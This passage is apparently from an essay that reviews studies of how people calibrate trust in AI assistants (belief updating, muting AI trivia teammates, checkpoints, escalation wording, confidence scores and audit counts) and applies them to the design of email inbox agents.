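Even people who see every mistake adjust their trust slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 American adults work with a simulated AI assistant set to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

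On average, participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under probability theory. If the evidence justified raising an estimate from 60% to 70%, a typical participant would raise it to about 65%. Participants who thought the AI was more accurate handed over more decisions to it.

Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. When their estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their starting estimate in the next was about 3 points higher, even though the AI's accuracy in the two tasks was unrelated. Similarly, an owner whose inbox agent summarises long threads well and never misfiles a receipt may assume, without evidence, that it also handles strangers' letters well.

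*The Belief Update Gate* (2026), by the same three researchers, reanalysed the data and found that the average combined two very different responses. Participants did not change their estimate after 67.3% of the rounds. When they did change it, they moved it almost as far as they should have. Some of the unchanged answers may reflect rounding or boredom with the slider. Still, participants who never changed an estimate finished each task with estimates about 30 percentage points from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21 points for the others.

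Biswas and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that a person's stated belief might change while her reliance stays the same. If so, an owner could say in a survey that her agent is worse than she had thought and still read only what it passes to her, so her answers would be a poor guide to whether she had started checking.

### When to mute an AI teammate

People who can directly stop an AI from acting benefit from doing so, though they usually do it late. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players competed in teams with 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, any team member could interrupt a question to answer it, but a wrong answer lost points and shut the whole team out of that question. Between questions, a team could mute an AI teammate, which stopped it from interrupting for the rest of the game.

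An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team would mute it. One AI interrupted a question to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it.

Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active. Gor and colleagues compared the timing of these decisions with the best possible timing, chosen with complete knowledge of the questions and of how the AIs would answer. Only 9% of the decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% came too early, by about ten questions on average. Teams still gained 79% of the points that perfect timing would have gained them, so late decisions were common but did limited harm.

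These players had nearly ideal conditions for calibrating their trust. They were experts, they learned of each wrong answer within seconds, and they lost points for it. An owner whose agent demotes unfamiliar mail has none of these advantages, so I expect her to stop trusting it much later, if at all.

### After checking stops

Some people are willing to trust an AI tool's work without further checks almost from the start. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built an AI tool for reviewing research literature that pauses at certain points for the user to approve its work. After about 15 minutes with the tool, 63 volunteers rated how far they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. Twenty-two chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, 22 were neutral and 19 gave low ratings.

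Islam and colleagues conclude that a checkpoint protects people only if they use it to verify the work. Likewise, a quarantine folder protects people only if they review what is in it. But the study recorded what people said rather than what they did, and most participants were students and researchers recruited through convenient channels. It shows that some people in such a group trust readily, but not how common this is among people who use inbox agents.

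Siegler took the slower route and stopped checking his inbox only after a few months. He became "okay with giving up the controls" partly because he found the agents very good at identifying what matters. He gives no count of missed messages, and once he stopped checking, he had fewer ways to notice them. His account shows how a user can come to rely on an agent, but not that the agents are accurate.

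Unlike most users, he can check one agent's summary against another's. He has been testing Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet at the same time, and each gives him a morning summary of the same inbox. He can spot when one leaves out a message that another includes, although all three might omit the same letter from a stranger. He will lose this check when he settles on a favourite.

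### How to word a handover

The wording an agent uses when it escalates an item affects what the person does. In 2022, Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues tested this with an AI system that passed difficult wildlife camera photographs to people. People judged the photographs more accurately when the system told them it had deferred but did not reveal its own prediction. This suggests that "I could not place this letter" is a better message from an inbox agent than "probably junk, but please check".

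Later experiments on related questions suggest the same thing. In Bono's experiment, a false verdict of "harmless" misled many security analysts. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants searched breast X-rays for cancers with the help of computer-generated marks. Those who searched before seeing the marks missed 21% of the cancers, while those who could choose when to use the marks missed 32%. The two groups were in separate experiments, so some of the gap may have other causes.

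The agent can explain why it escalated the letter without saying whether the letter is important. For example, it can write "First message from this address; mentions a hearing on 14 January", which gives the owner two facts and lets her judge. This may also change what she counts as a mistake, since the agent would be right that it did not recognise the furniture dealer even though the dealer's letter was unimportant. This might protect her trust in practice, but that is a guess.

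Studies of explanations give mixed results. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people who saw an explanation of an automated aid's advice rated their trust at 5.49 out of 7, while people who saw none rated it at 5.03. But both groups followed the aid equally often when it was wrong.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* found that people followed a collision-avoidance aid's correct but counterintuitive advice 61% of the time, up from 48% in an earlier version of the study. More compliance is an improvement only when the advice is right, as it was in these trials.

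The trivia teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. But they also favored explanations with superficial features, such as quotations, although the AI's grasp of the question was a better sign that it was correct. An agent that quotes a fraudster's invented deadline could therefore make the fraud more convincing, unless it also labels the sender as unverified.

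### Confidence scores

Confidence scores often fail to improve decisions. This is the main objection to showing one beside each decision, as many designers would, so that the user knows when to check. When the trivia players revised an answer based on the AIs' scores, they were right only 52.3% of the time. The scores came from different systems, and 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. Biswas and colleagues also cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence displays helped people calibrate their trust, but this was not enough to guarantee better joint decisions.

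Even calibrated scores may not tell items apart. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this separately as discrimination, which is whether successes get higher scores than failures. An agent that rated each of ten unfamiliar messages "95% likely to be unimportant" would be perfectly calibrated if 5% of such messages mattered, but the owner couldn't tell from the scores which one to open.

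An agent could reasonably show a score for receipts and newsletters, where it has a long record, and write "no basis for an estimate" beside the court letter.

### Counts and audited miss rates

A daily count such as "184 messages set aside, 9 from senders you have never written to" would remind the owner that the agent is making decisions she does not see. Biswas and colleagues recommend a similar visible record, such as how many of the assistant's answers the user has verified, but they did not test it. The trivia tournament offers some indirect support for showing a record. Players began with no information about the AIs, but the order in which teams chose them came to match the AIs' performance fairly well, so people can learn from a record they can see.

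A count of set-aside messages shows only how much the agent hid, and a large number might impress her. To judge the agent's accuracy, she needs audit results, such as "you checked 60 of these last month, and 3 mattered". These would give her some of the information that Dixon's students got from the flashing screen. With that feedback, students whose aid missed most failures stayed alert and reported all but about 5% of the failures it missed.

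She might still misread the figure. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, possibly because they expect it to be flawless. She might abandon an agent that saves her hours because of three misses. Or she might not change her mind at all, like most participants in most rounds of Biswas's experiment. Reporting the time lost to misses next to the time saved would at least let her compare them fairly.

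An agent probably won't gain much trust by catching others' mistakes. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with an adviser, who in some versions overlooked an invalid choice. Participants trusted the adviser less after a mistake, but they did not trust the AI assistant more when it caught one. If the owner's agent recovers a letter from her spam folder, she may blame the filter and think no better of the agent.

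### Letting the user set the threshold

Of the controls in these studies, muting is the closest to a user-set threshold, and it helped eight of nine teams. Gor and colleagues recommend finer controls, such as settings by topic or difficulty. With these, the owner could let the agent demote messages from unknown marketers and still have it escalate anything that mentions a court.

People may not use such freedom well. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that in most studies people use an alarm system's advice less than they should, and often do worse with its help than the system would do alone. This conflicts with the ready trust reported in Islam's survey. The two findings may well describe different situations, since only people who are doing a task themselves, rather than handing it over, have their own judgment to prefer.

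The owner's one-sided view of the agent's mistakes can also mislead her after she changes the setting. If she makes the agent interrupt less, her days become quieter, which seems to confirm that she was right.

The agent could offset this by showing what a stricter setting would have done to messages she has already judged: "This would have spared you 120 interruptions last month and hidden 4 messages you answered." She would then see both kinds of error before choosing. But the estimate covers only last month's mail, so if no court wrote to her that month, it would miss the risk of hiding a summons.
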